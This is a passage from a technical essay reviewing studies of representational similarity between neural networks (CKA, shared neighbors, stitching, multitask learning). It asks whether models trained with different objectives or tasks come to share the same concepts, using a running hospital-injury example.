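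This result means that a high CKA between two language models is not, on its own, evidence that they learned the same concepts. It doesn't show that training makes concepts less alike, because the similarity between untrained networks may reflect superficial properties of the text, while the similarity between trained ones, though lower overall, may reflect more of its meaning. The size of the difference is also uncertain, since trained models scored 0.830 to 0.897 in another part of the study.

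In the same study, the models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve a calculation correctly. The overall result fits poorly with the idea that models become alike by representing the world accurately, because that idea predicts the most agreement where the models succeed.

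Usama and Chang also divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models were more alike in how they processed the question than in how they produced the answer. A probe trained on one model could predict whether another would answer correctly in 66% of cases, slightly better than the 63% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe used changed at most 7% of a model's answers. Of the five senses of sharing a concept, the models showed some common readout but little evidence of common use. The test is limited because it removed only information that a linear probe could find.

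### Whether a concept covers the same cases

If two models agreed exactly on the distances between all the inputs tested, one model's representation of those inputs would be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other's. Any linear rule that picks out injuries among those inputs in one model would then have an exact counterpart in the other. This would settle the question of coverage, but only for the inputs tested.

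Actual scores fall short of that, and even a CKA very close to 1 gives no such guarantee. Suppose a model's representations vary in four independent directions. Three account for 33% of the variation each, and the fourth, injury, accounts for 1%. A second model is identical except that it lacks the injury direction. The CKA between them is about 0.9998, but no probe could recover injury from the second model unless another direction carried the same information. A model can therefore lack a concept that accounts for little of the variation, as consent might in a collection of photographs, without much effect on the score.

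Shared neighbors are closer to what coverage requires. If a new photograph has the same neighbors in two models, a rule that classifies it by the majority label among those neighbors gives the same answer in both. But different neighbors can also give the same answer. For a photograph of a burned hand, the neighbors might be ten injured hands in the same position in a vision model, and ten other burns in a language model. The overlap would be 0, yet the rule would classify the photograph as an injury in both. So the drop to 0.008 in the largest comparison is compatible with complete agreement about which pictures show injuries.

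Models can also disagree about some cases despite a high neighbor score, because the score is an average. If 1% of the photographs are borderline cases, total disagreement about their neighbors lowers the score by at most 0.01. Models may also disagree more about rare cases, since Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models agree less about rare words than common ones. The pattern they found is consistent with an error that halves when a word is four times as frequent.

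In a spanning tree, the long links between groups matter most to coverage. Cutting the longest link in model A's tree separates the four photographs of damage from the picnic and the party, while cutting the longest in model B's separates the four photographs of people from the cup and the car. The trees share 60% of their links, but one yields the concept "damaged" and the other "contains people". The evidence of convergence is also weakest for these long links.

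A direct test of coverage would compare how two models classify difficult cases. An experimenter could train one probe for injury on the triage network and another on the insurer's network, using the same clear examples, such as fractures and burns, and then count how often the two probes disagree about bruises that heal untreated.

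## Comparisons of models trained with different objectives

The triage network and the insurer's network learn from the same photographs and differ only in what they predict. Most real comparisons use finished models that also differ in architecture and training data, so any difference between two models may have several causes. The experiments that change only the objective mostly use small networks and simple pictures.

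### The same pictures with different labels

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment closest to the hospital example. They made pictures that each combine a geometric shape, a digit and a color, then trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on identical pictures, changing only the labels. The table gives the CKA scores from the line they fitted to their results.

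| Labels for the two networks | CKA |
|---|---|
| Nothing in common (shape for one, digit for the other) | 0.01 |
| One attribute in common (for example, shape and digit for one, shape and color for the other) | 0.33 |
| Identical (shape, digit and color for both) | 0.65 |

Networks trained on identical labels scored only about 0.65 because they started from different random weights. Relative to that score, networks that shared no labels had almost no similarity in their representations. The effect persisted on small photographs of animals and vehicles that neither network had seen in training, where the fitted score rose from 0.10 to 0.44.

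This experiment is close to the pixel game played with real networks. The set has 800 classes, one for every combination of 8 shapes, 10 digits and 10 colors, so the shape should give little or no help in predicting the digit. In a hospital's photographs, urgent injuries also tend to be expensive, so the triage network and the insurer's network should have more in common than the shape network and the digit network. Another limitation is that the number of classes grew from about 10 to 800 along with the overlap, so the networks with identical labels also had a richer task. The multitask argument of Huh and colleagues implies that a richer task alone would make networks more alike, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the overlap.

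Li, Vu and colleagues also kept the task the same and varied how many training pictures two networks shared. On photographs from 100 classes, CKA rose from 0.45 with no shared pictures to 0.57 when all were shared. Sharing pictures made only a modest difference when both sets came from the same source. The experiment didn't test the more worrying case, in which the sources differ.

To compare the causes, the researchers calculated how much information the degree of overlap gives about the CKA score. The result was 0.36 for shared data, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 when both increased together. These figures come from different datasets and measure how well overlap predicts the score, not how much it changes the score, so they are weak evidence that tasks matter more than data.

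### Sixty-four vision models

The most extensive comparison of larger networks is *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, by Laure Ciernik and colleagues. It covers 64 vision models. Of these, 30 learned to classify labeled pictures, 14 learned to match pictures with text, and 20 were *self-supervised*, meaning their training targets came from the pictures themselves, as in contrastive learning and masked reconstruction.

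Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA for every pair of models on 23 datasets, which include everyday photographs, satellite images and medical scans. They wanted to know whether models that resemble each other on one dataset also do so on another. With 64 models there are 2,016 pairs, so each dataset gives a list of 2,016 scores. For two datasets $A$ and $B$ with lists $s_A$ and $s_B$, they calculated the correlation

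$$\rho_{AB} = \mathrm{corr}(s_A, s_B)$$

Suppose three pairs of models have similarity scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on photographs of dogs, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on satellite images. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, although every score has changed. A high correlation therefore means that the pairs' relative similarity is stable across datasets, but the models in a pair can still be dissimilar on every dataset.

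Across all pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. At that average, the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in scores on another, so which models look alike depends considerably on the test pictures. Results on medical images and aircraft photographs were especially different from those on the other datasets.

Ciernik and colleagues mapped the models by similarity on three of the datasets and found that they grouped by objective. All the image-text models and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters, while there was no obvious grouping by architecture or size. The image-text models were the most similar to one another. Self-supervised models were less alike, but their similarity to one another and to other kinds of model was the most stable across datasets. The similarity between classifiers and image-text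 models was the least stable.

One possible reason is that models trained on labels or captions learn features for particular categories, and these features don't carry over to pictures without those categories. Two classifiers might then represent pictures of dogs similarly, but not satellite images. Another possible reason, less related to the objective itself, is that researchers usually take a self-supervised model's representation from a layer that may be further from its training task, where the task could have less influence. Ciernik and colleagues leave this for future work.

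They also checked whether architecture could explain the pattern. For each of the three kinds of objective, they chose two reference models, a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) and a large vision transformer. The pattern was the same for both architectures. Even the reference classifiers and image-text models had more stable relations with self-supervised models than with models of their own kind. The objective also remained the main factor under a version of CKA that gives more weight to short distances, although relations among classifiers were then more stable than relations among image-text models.

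### Separating the objective from the training data

The grouping of the 64 models by objective is hard to interpret because models with different objectives usually learn from different data.

| Training data | Classification | Self-supervised | Image-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | 21 | 16 | 0 |
| ImageNet-21k (about 21,000 classes) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Collections of 142 to 700 million images | 0 | 4 | 7 |
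| Collections of billions of images | 0 | 0 | 7 |

No image-text model learned from either version of ImageNet, and no classifier learned from the larger collections. The image-text models might therefore resemble one another because they all learned from captioned pictures on the web, rather than because of their shared objective. The comparison between classification and self-supervision is more reliable because 21 classifiers and 16 self-supervised models learned from the same ImageNet-1k photographs.

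In a smaller test, Ciernik and colleagues kept the objective fixed and changed the data. They used four convolutional architectures that other researchers had trained as classifiers, once on ImageNet-1k and once on photographs of places. The networks trained on places had more stable relations, so the data can affect the result even when the objective stays the same. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that a narrow domain leaves fewer ways to solve the task. If so, networks may agree stably because they specialize in the same domain, without sharing a broader representation of the world.

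In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared seven image-text models with the same architecture and objective but different web collections. The models differed less than seven models chosen at random would, which suggests that the choice of web collection matters little, at least for the property measured. But the data did seem to matter when they were narrow enough. In a separate group of four models that differed only in their training pictures, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 on this measure, while those trained on diverse objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

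### Which dimensions recur

The property that Mahner and colleagues measured is how often the same dimension appears in different models. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 pictures of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model they made a table $S$ of the similarities between pictures and approximated it as

$$S \approx WW^{\mathsf T}$$

where $W$ has one row per picture, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension and records how strongly each picture belongs to it. One column might have high values for food and low values for everything else. They then matched each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model and measured how closely the matched columns agreed. After correction for chance, a dimension's *universality* is its average agreement across the other 161 models.

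The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. When the analysis was repeated on the same model, its dimensions typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recur only imperfectly across models.

People looked at the top pictures for a sample of dimensions. They found a common object or idea in 80% of the most universal dimensions, sometimes along with a similar appearance, and no pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. The dimensions that models share are therefore mostly ones that people can name. However, a dimension's universality had almost no relation to how much it contributed to its model's similarity table (a typical correlation of 0.08 within a model). Two models can share dimensions for animals and food but differ in much of their remaining structure.

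Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor, including the objective, accounts for universality. They tested the objective in three groups of models. Within each group, the models had similar or identical architectures and the same training data.

| What differed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visual task, such as recognizing objects or removing noise | 23 | A clear effect, with about 60% of the variation related to the type of task |
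| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 | Contrastive models scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| Contrastive training on pictures, image-text matching, or both | 9 | Image-text models scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant |

In the first group, models that learned to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by models trained on three-dimensional structure, geometric tasks, and two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise. The objective clearly had an effect, but it is not the whole explanation, because every model in the group scored far below the median for the full set. The other two groups are too small to show that the objective doesn't matter or has only a small effect. In the group of nine, the objective accounts for an estimated 38% of the variation, which would be a large effect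 if it held up in a bigger sample.

### Earlier findings about errors and layers

Early comparisons of self-supervised and supervised models gave the impression that the objective hardly matters. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight contrastive networks with 24 classifiers. They asked whether two networks make mistakes on the same pictures more often than their accuracies would lead one to expect. The measure is

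$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both networks get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two networks that are each right 80% of the time would agree in this sense on 68% of pictures by chance (64% both right and 4% both wrong). If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

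A contrastive network and a classifier shared errors as consistently as two networks trained with the same kind of objective. Both kinds also failed similarly on very noisy pictures, where each network tended to give one answer for almost everything, such as "knife" for a standard classifier and "clock" for three contrastive networks. Most of the contrastive networks also relied more on texture than on shape, as classifiers do.

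This is evidence about coverage, but all the networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet photographs, and the contrastive ones needed a final layer trained on ImageNet labels to classify images. These similarities may account for some of the shared errors. SimCLR, one of the contrastive methods, was a partial exception because it performed better on some kinds of noise and relied less on texture. Geirhos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from its objective or from the particular ways its training altered the images.

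Two studies from 2021 found that the training objective mainly affects the last few layers of a network. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg and colleagues compared SimCLR with ordinary classification in the same architecture. The representations were similar in the middle layers but diverged rapidly in the last few, which fit each objective closely. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring a classifier during training and found differences only in the last few layers. Objectives that separated the classes more sharply produced features that were less useful for other tasks.

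If the middle layers of the insurer's network keep most of what the photographs show and only the last layers reduce this to expense, a probe on a middle layer might still find injury. Ciernik and colleagues generally compared models near the output, where the objective should have the most effect, so their results may overstate how much the models differ in earlier layers.

Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, found support for this more optimistic reading in stitching experiments. They joined self-supervised and supervised networks of the same architecture with little or no loss of accuracy. The networks could still diverge near the output, because a stitching layer can discard information that the classification task doesn't need. The result also does not show that the two networks share concepts that the task never uses.

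Later work found larger differences within self-supervised learning. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park et al., 2023) compared contrastive learning with masked reconstruction. The contrastive models captured more of an object's overall shape, especially in later layers, while the masked models relied more on texture and fine detail. These tendencies match what the two objectives reward. The early finding of similarity may therefore apply mainly to classification and contrastive learning, which both train a network to tell pictures apart.

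### Models that classify and models that generate

Unlike a classifier, a *generative* model learns how probable a picture is, or how to produce new ones like it. When researchers compare the two, the models usually differ in architecture and data as well as in objective. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided this by training one architecture on the same data with different mixes of the two objectives.

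Their method uses the fact that a classifier's outputs can serve both purposes. Suppose a network's scores for "cat" and "dog" are 5 and 1 for one picture, and 1 and −3 for another. The gap is 4 in both cases, so the network considers a cat about 98% likely either way. But if the sum of the exponentials of the scores measures how probable the picture is, the first picture is about $e^4$, or 55, times as probable as the second. A pure classifier gains nothing from getting this overall level right, while a generative model has to. Training maximizes

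$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, c\,\mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards correct labels, $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards a good model of the pictures, and $c$ keeps the two at a comparable strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the network is a pure classifier, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is purely generative.

Chang Ortega and colleagues tested the networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. As the generative share increased, the networks classified the pictures by shape more often. The best mixed models did so in nearly 70% of cases, well above the rate for standard classifiers. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that texture is often enough to identify an object, so a classifier can rely on it alone, whereas a generative model has to give high probability to pictures that are coherent as a whole.

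In a further test, they adjusted the pictures in small steps to make them more probable according to each network. This made networks with a generative share of at least 0.3 choose the shape more often, but had almost no effect on the pure classifier. The preference for shape therefore seems to be part of what the networks learned about pictures from the generative objective.

This is stronger evidence than a difference in CKA, because networks with the same architecture and data assigned different labels to the same picture. Two networks could agree on ordinary photographs of burns, which have a distinctive texture, and of dislocated shoulders, which have a distinctive outline, but still disagree about an unusual one, such as a dislocated shoulder under thick clothing. However, the preference for shape may come partly from relying less on fine detail, rather than from understanding whole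 objects. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a finding that blurring the pictures given to an ordinary classifier reproduces part of the apparent advantage of generative models.

The label "generative" also covers objectives with different effects. Masked reconstruction involves generating part of a picture, yet Park and colleagues found that it favors texture. The effect seems to depend on what the objective rewards the model for learning, such as a patch's surroundings when it fills in a small patch, or how the parts fit together when it judges a whole picture.

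The same study revisited an earlier finding that an unsupervised generative model predicted people's judgments of gloss better than a supervised classifier. Researchers had attributed the difference to generative learning, but with the architecture held fixed, the pure classifier did better than the purely generative model, and a model that mixed the two objectives did best. The original comparison had probably confused the effect of architecture with that of the objective, and other comparisons of finished models may have the same problem.

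Language models offer fewer comparisons of this kind, since most of them learn by next-token prediction. Diffusion language models instead learn to recover a whole passage from a noisy version, using context on both sides of each word. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way could skip enough layers to save up to 18.75% of their computation and still keep over 90% of their performance, while the performance of next-token models collapsed under the same treatment. The objective may therefore affect how a language model distributes work among its layers. But two models could build the same concept of injury in different numbers of steps, so this result is not evidence that their concepts differ. The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from the effects of architecture and starting weights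 in such comparisons.

### One objective with different visual inputs

If the objective strongly affects representations, giving different models the same objective should make them more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested this with world models, which predict what will happen next when a robot or other agent takes an action. In each model, a frozen image network turned the camera picture into a representation, and a trainable predictor used it to forecast the next representation. The image networks had been trained with different objectives, including masked reconstruction and image-text matching. The predictors all had the same objective, forecasting, in five simulated tasks such as navigating a maze and moving a rope.

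The predictors' internal layers were compared by mutual kNN, with a model built on DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, as the reference. After the first round of training, most predictors were less similar to the reference than their image networks had been. By the tenth round, similarity had often risen again, especially for models whose image networks were transformers. In some tasks, the predictors moved further from the structure of their image networks as they became more alike, so they had not simply returned to that structure. This supports the idea that a shared objective can produce new agreement. Extending training to as many as 50 rounds did not steadily increase the agreement.

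The model built on ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed far from the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet also had a different training history and doesn't divide a picture into patches as the transformers do. It was the weakest planner in all but one task, so poor performance might explain some of the gap. The objective was also only partly shared, because the predictors had the same form of task but each had to forecast the output of its own image network.

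Stitching gave mixed results. In the maze, planning succeeded 72% to 90% of the time when the first three layers of one predictor were combined with the last three of another. In a harder task with a wall, combinations of the DINOv2 model and the image-text model succeeded 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the original models. When the first three layers came from the masked-reconstruction model, success fell to 2% or less, although that model succeeded 56% of the time on its own. Because the translators between the layers were small neural networks, which are more powerful than the linear layer used in other stitching tests, their failure in the wall task is good evidence that the early layers of one model lacked something useful to another.

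### Two objectives that agree on order but not on distance

Even two objectives that teach exactly the same relations can lead to different distances. Shi and colleagues prove this for two kinds of contrastive learning in a world with a finite number of inputs. Let $K(x,x')$ be the true similarity between two inputs, with a value of 1 for any input and itself. During training, input $x$ appears together with $x'$ with a probability proportional to

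$$P(x')\,e^{K(x,x')/t}$$

where $P(x')$ is how common $x'$ is, and $t$, called the temperature, controls how strongly the pairing favors similar inputs. The theorem also assumes that the constant which turns these values into probabilities is the same for every $x$.

One learner uses InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive objective, and the other uses a spectral contrastive objective. With enough data, the first recovers $K$ and the second recovers $e^{(K-1)/t}$. Up to a scale and a shift, the first quantity is the logarithm of the second. In the earlier example, ambulances were 20 times as common near a siren as in general, so the first learner in effect records $\log 20$, or about 3, and the second records 20.

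For inputs like these, the squared distance is $D = 2 - 2K$. Substituting this into the second learner's result gives its squared distance as a function of the first's:

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

At $t = 0.5$, the function compresses long distances more than short ones.

| Squared distance for the InfoNCE learner | Squared distance for the spectral learner |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
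| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.73 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the largest value is 4 times the smallest in the first and only about 2.2 times in the second. More data can't remove this difference, and CKA stays below 1. By contrast, lowering the temperature in the InfoNCE learner's objective only rescales the learner's distances, which doesn't affect CKA.

Whether such a difference affects a concept depends on how a system uses the distances. A rule that gives a new photograph the label of its nearest example produces the same label for both learners, but a rule that chooses the label with the smaller average squared distance may not. Suppose that for the first learner, a photograph has squared distances of 0.5 and 2 from two examples of injury, and 1.2 from each of two examples without injury. The averages are 1.25 and 1.20, so the rule labels the photograph "no injury". For the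 second learner, the averages are 1.26 and 1.40, so the same rule labels it "injury".

In simulations that met the theorem's conditions, Shi and colleagues checked whether the two learners ranked all distances among eight inputs in the same order. The rankings never matched exactly with up to 268 million training examples, but they did in 94 of 96 cases with about 17 billion. In neural networks trained on 500,000 small pictures, the prediction failed. All 64 pairs of networks fell short of the preset standard for agreement even on nearest neighbors, and allowing for a distortion like $g$ removed only 15% of the mismatch that remained after a linear adjustment. These networks therefore differed by more than the theorem describes, which is the smallest difference one might hope for between two objectives.

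Distances can also differ between models trained with the same objective. Shi and colleagues also trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs, using the same objective but different random starting weights. Without further constraints, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each finite sample size met the criterion for agreement on distances. With a standard penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably once they had enough data. Comparisons of objectives therefore need repeated runs of each one, to show how much two models differ when the objective is the same.

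### Whether better models differ less

The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that differences in representation due to the training objective shrink as models improve, but the larger comparisons of vision models give it mixed support.

Ciernik and colleagues checked whether models with similar accuracy on a dataset also have similar representations of it. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, they usually did, and no pair of highly accurate models had very different representations. On ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 varied classes, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more clues, such as the background, so models can get the right answer in more ways. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, which predicts that a more varied task should leave fewer good representations.

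Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's average universality and its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or number of parameters (0.08). But the models differed in many respects at once, so a trend might still appear if only size or only accuracy varied.

A better test would be to train networks of increasing size on the same data, once with each of two objectives, and measure whether the gap between the resulting representations narrows as the networks grow. None of these comparisons did this. A defender of the hypothesis can also object that many of these models learned only one task, whereas the strongest argument for convergence is about models that have to perform many tasks.

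## Whether training on many tasks removes the dependence

Huh and colleagues' multitask hypothesis is that models become more alike as they are trained on more tasks. Researchers can test this by building a small artificial world whose hidden structure they know and training models on several tasks that depend on that structure.

### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built such a world from the map positions of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people. Each city has a random number as its label, which gives no hint of its location. Without receiving any coordinates, small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to complete short lines of text, such as a request for the distance between cities 865 and 4879 followed by the answer, 769.

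The seven tasks are to find the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the area of a triangle, an angle, and the perimeter of a polygon, and to determine whether a city lies inside the region that other cities enclose and whether two line segments cross.

Models trained on only one task arranged the cities differently. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, the compass task separate clusters, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates from every model except the one for crossing, which the network failed to learn when trained on it alone. The other six models therefore met the readout condition for sharing a concept but organized the cities differently, with a CKA as low as 0.48 between tasks.

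Missing information doesn't explain these differences. The distance model was the least similar to the rest, even though the distances between all pairs of cities determine the whole map apart from its position, rotation and mirror image.

Training on two tasks made the models much more alike.

| Models compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| One task each, different tasks | As low as 0.48 |
| Two tasks each, different combinations | Above 0.84 for every pair |
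| The same two tasks, different starting weights | At least 0.89 |

Models with no task in common had an average similarity of about 0.85 in the later layers, whether each had learned two tasks or three. This made them almost as similar as two runs of the same training. The crossing task also became learnable when paired with any other task.

These scores are too high to be due to chance, because the comparison covered thousands of cities, each represented by only 256 numbers. The shared architecture alone doesn't explain them either, since the model that failed to learn crossing had a CKA near zero with the others.

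Each model also trained on the same number of lines, 42 million. But each task had its own million lines, so a model with one task repeated the same million 42 times, while a model with two tasks saw twice as many different examples. Part of the effect may come from more varied examples rather than the tasks themselves. Park calls the result partial evidence for the multitask hypothesis because all the models had the same architecture and the same kind of input.

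The map is also an easy case, since every task depends on the same two coordinates. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much less convergence in a richer world. They trained transformers on 32 properties of permutations (reorderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$, with $n$ up to 30). One property is the number of descents, or places where a smaller number immediately follows a larger one. For example, [3, 1, 4, 2] has two.

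Pairs of models trained on one property each had an average CKA of 0.14 when the two properties were mathematically related and 0.09 when they weren't. When each model learned four properties, with none shared between the two models, the averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.36. Training on more tasks seems to have made the representations more similar, but the scores stayed far below 0.85. A likely reason is that four properties leave most of a long permutation undetermined, whereas two numbers completely describe a city's position.

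Two models can also have a low CKA even though they use a common method. The number of "recoils" in a permutation is the number of descents in its inverse, the permutation that undoes it. When Meng and colleagues gave a permutation to the descents model and its inverse to the recoils model, the models' representations were more similar than when both received the same permutation. Applying the matching transformation increased similarity for all eight relations they tested. The descents and recoils models may perform similar calculations on different aspects of the input, which a comparison on identical inputs would miss.

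### Counting the possible solutions

The multitask hypothesis concerns how many solutions remain, and researchers can try to count them all only in tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 parts that could each compute XOR on their own. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of simpler gates.

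They then trained networks of this size to compute up to six gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of interpretations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that.

This fits the hypothesis only loosely, because Méloux and colleagues counted descriptions of individual networks, not the different networks that could do the same task. Their results fit less well with the related claim that larger networks are more likely to converge. When they widened the hidden layers of single-gate networks from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Larger networks have more parts to count, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that extra capacity can allow more solutions.

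### When the tasks determine the hidden values

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, prove that under certain conditions, a system that performs enough tasks must represent the hidden structure behind them. In their setting, each input has $D$ hidden values, written as a vector $x^*$. The system receives repeated noisy measurements of $x^*$, scrambled by a fixed function that loses no information. Each task is a yes-or-no question about which side of a straight boundary $x^*$ lies on:

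$$c_i^{\mathsf T}x^* > b_i$$

The vector $c_i$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and $b_i$ sets the boundary's position. An optimal system gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question, given the measurements so far. The theorem requires at least $D$ tasks whose vectors $c_i$ span all $D$ dimensions, and some noise in the measurements. Under these conditions, the internal state of any optimal system must encode $\mu$, the best estimate of $x^*$.

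The case of two hidden values shows why. Let $x_1$ be the depth of a wound and $x_2$ its extent, each measured from the average, and let the two questions be whether $x_1 > 0$ and whether $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 > 0$. After several measurements, the remaining uncertainty in any direction is 0.1. The correct probability for each question is

$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i^{\mathsf T}\mu - b_i}{0.1}\right)$$

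where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. If the system answers 84% and 97.7%, these probabilities correspond to 1 and 2 standard deviations. The estimate therefore lies 0.1 beyond the first boundary and 0.2 beyond the second, so $x_1 = 0.1$ and $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 0.2$, which gives $x_2 = 0.175$. Anyone who has the two probabilities can calculate both hidden values, so a system that produces the probabilities must encode those values.

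Each probability restricts the estimate to a line parallel to one boundary, and two lines that aren't parallel meet at a single point. If the questions were whether $x_1 > 0$ and whether $x_1 > 0.2$, the lines would be parallel and the answers would give no information about the wound's extent.

The noise is necessary because without it, every correct answer is 0% or 100%, however far the wound is from the boundary. In experiments, recurrent networks trained without noise did not form a two-dimensional map of the hidden values, and more noise during training made a linear probe for those values generalize better. The argument also assumes straight boundaries. For curved ones, it holds only approximately, where the boundary is nearly straight at the scale of the noise.

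Real networks are not optimal, but Vafidis and colleagues show that if a network's errors on different tasks are independent, their effect on the estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks. Assuming independence is optimistic if the network learned all its tasks from the same photographs, because a bias in the photographs could affect every answer.

The natural-latent theorem guarantees only that one system's latent determines another's, and the translation may be hard to compute. But here the functions networks commonly use to produce probabilities closely resemble $\Phi$, so the hidden values are approximately a linear function of the activity just before the output, and a linear probe should find them.

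Two such networks can still be organized differently. In the wound example, a change along the direction the two questions share affects the activity twice as much as an equal change at right angles to it. A network trained on two other questions would stretch the space in a different direction, which would lower the CKA between the two networks. With many boundaries in random directions, the stretching evens out, so additional tasks can make the distances in the two networks more alike even after the hidden values are readable.

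The experiments generally agreed with the theorem. Probes did poorly when there were fewer tasks than hidden values. On transformers, they did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as hidden values, while on recurrent networks they improved more gradually when there were many hidden values. Vafidis and colleagues tested the probes on combinations of hidden values that were not used to fit them. With two hidden values, for example, they fitted the probes on three quarters of the space and tested them on the remaining quarter.

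Vafidis and colleagues conclude that convergence depends mainly on how diverse and comprehensive the tasks are. This is closer to Kulveit's view that shared conditions produce the convergence than to the view that the world alone determines the concepts. Two learners with different tasks should agree about the hidden values if both sets of tasks cover them, but the theorem doesn't apply to anything the tasks leave out.

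### A dimension that no task touches

Suppose a hospital's records have a third hidden value, whether the patient agreed to the treatment. A network might learn to predict recovery time, bed use, the choice of drugs and the final bill, all of which might depend only on the wound's depth and extent. Training on even a thousand such tasks would not reward the network for representing consent.

Actual networks do discard much of the information their tasks don't require. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) simulated inputs by scrambling five hidden values into patterns of activity with nearly 200 dimensions. They trained networks on these inputs to answer random yes-or-no questions, each with a straight boundary between the yes and no answers. With one question, the representation before the output collapsed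 to a single dimension. With two, it was mostly two-dimensional.

The full structure appeared only when there were more questions than hidden values. With eight questions, a classifier fitted on one half of the space was right more than 90% of the time on the other half. With nine questions, the same kind of test for predicting the exact hidden values gave an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.8.

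Adding tasks doesn't help if they have nothing in common. Johnston and Fusi divided the hidden space into boxes and randomly assigned each box a "yes" or "no". Networks trained on 15 of these random questions did not recover the hidden values. But networks that learned 15 ordinary questions kept most of the structure even when they also had to learn more than 45 random ones. Unrelated tasks therefore don't necessarily displace a concept that enough other tasks support.

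A neglected dimension may also persist faintly instead of disappearing. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the equations of training for a simplified linear network. They describe the representation as a sum of patterns, such as a difference between injured and uninjured patients, and the strength $\lambda_m$ of each pattern changes at the rate

$$\dot\lambda_m = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda_m\,\lambda_m^{x}\,\lambda_m^{y}}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2}$$

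where $\lambda_m^{x}$ and $\lambda_m^{y}$ are the strengths of the pattern in the inputs and in the training targets, and $\gamma$ is a constant. If the targets don't depend on the pattern, $\lambda_m^{y}$ is zero and so is the rate of change. The network keeps whatever trace of the pattern it had at the start while the rewarded patterns grow around it. A probe might still find the trace. In practice, training often includes a penalty that shrinks all weights, which would probably wear the trace away.

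Even a concept that the tasks do reward depends partly on the inputs. Yang and colleagues measure whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts. For injury, their score $\alpha$ would be the cosine of the angle between the direction from uninjured to injured adults and the direction from uninjured to injured children. At $\alpha = 1$, the directions are identical, which helps a probe fitted on adults to work on children. In the linear network, training ends at

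$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ compares how much the effect of injury on the inputs differs between adults and children with how much injury affects the inputs overall, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the targets. If both ratios are 0.25, $\alpha$ ends at 0.6. If the targets treat injury identically in both groups, $\nu_y$ is 0 and $\alpha$ ends at 1, however different the photographs are. But in networks with ReLU neurons, a common nonlinear type, the inputs mattered more and the targets less. A hospital that labels injuries consistently might therefore still get a network whose concept of injury differs between adults and children.

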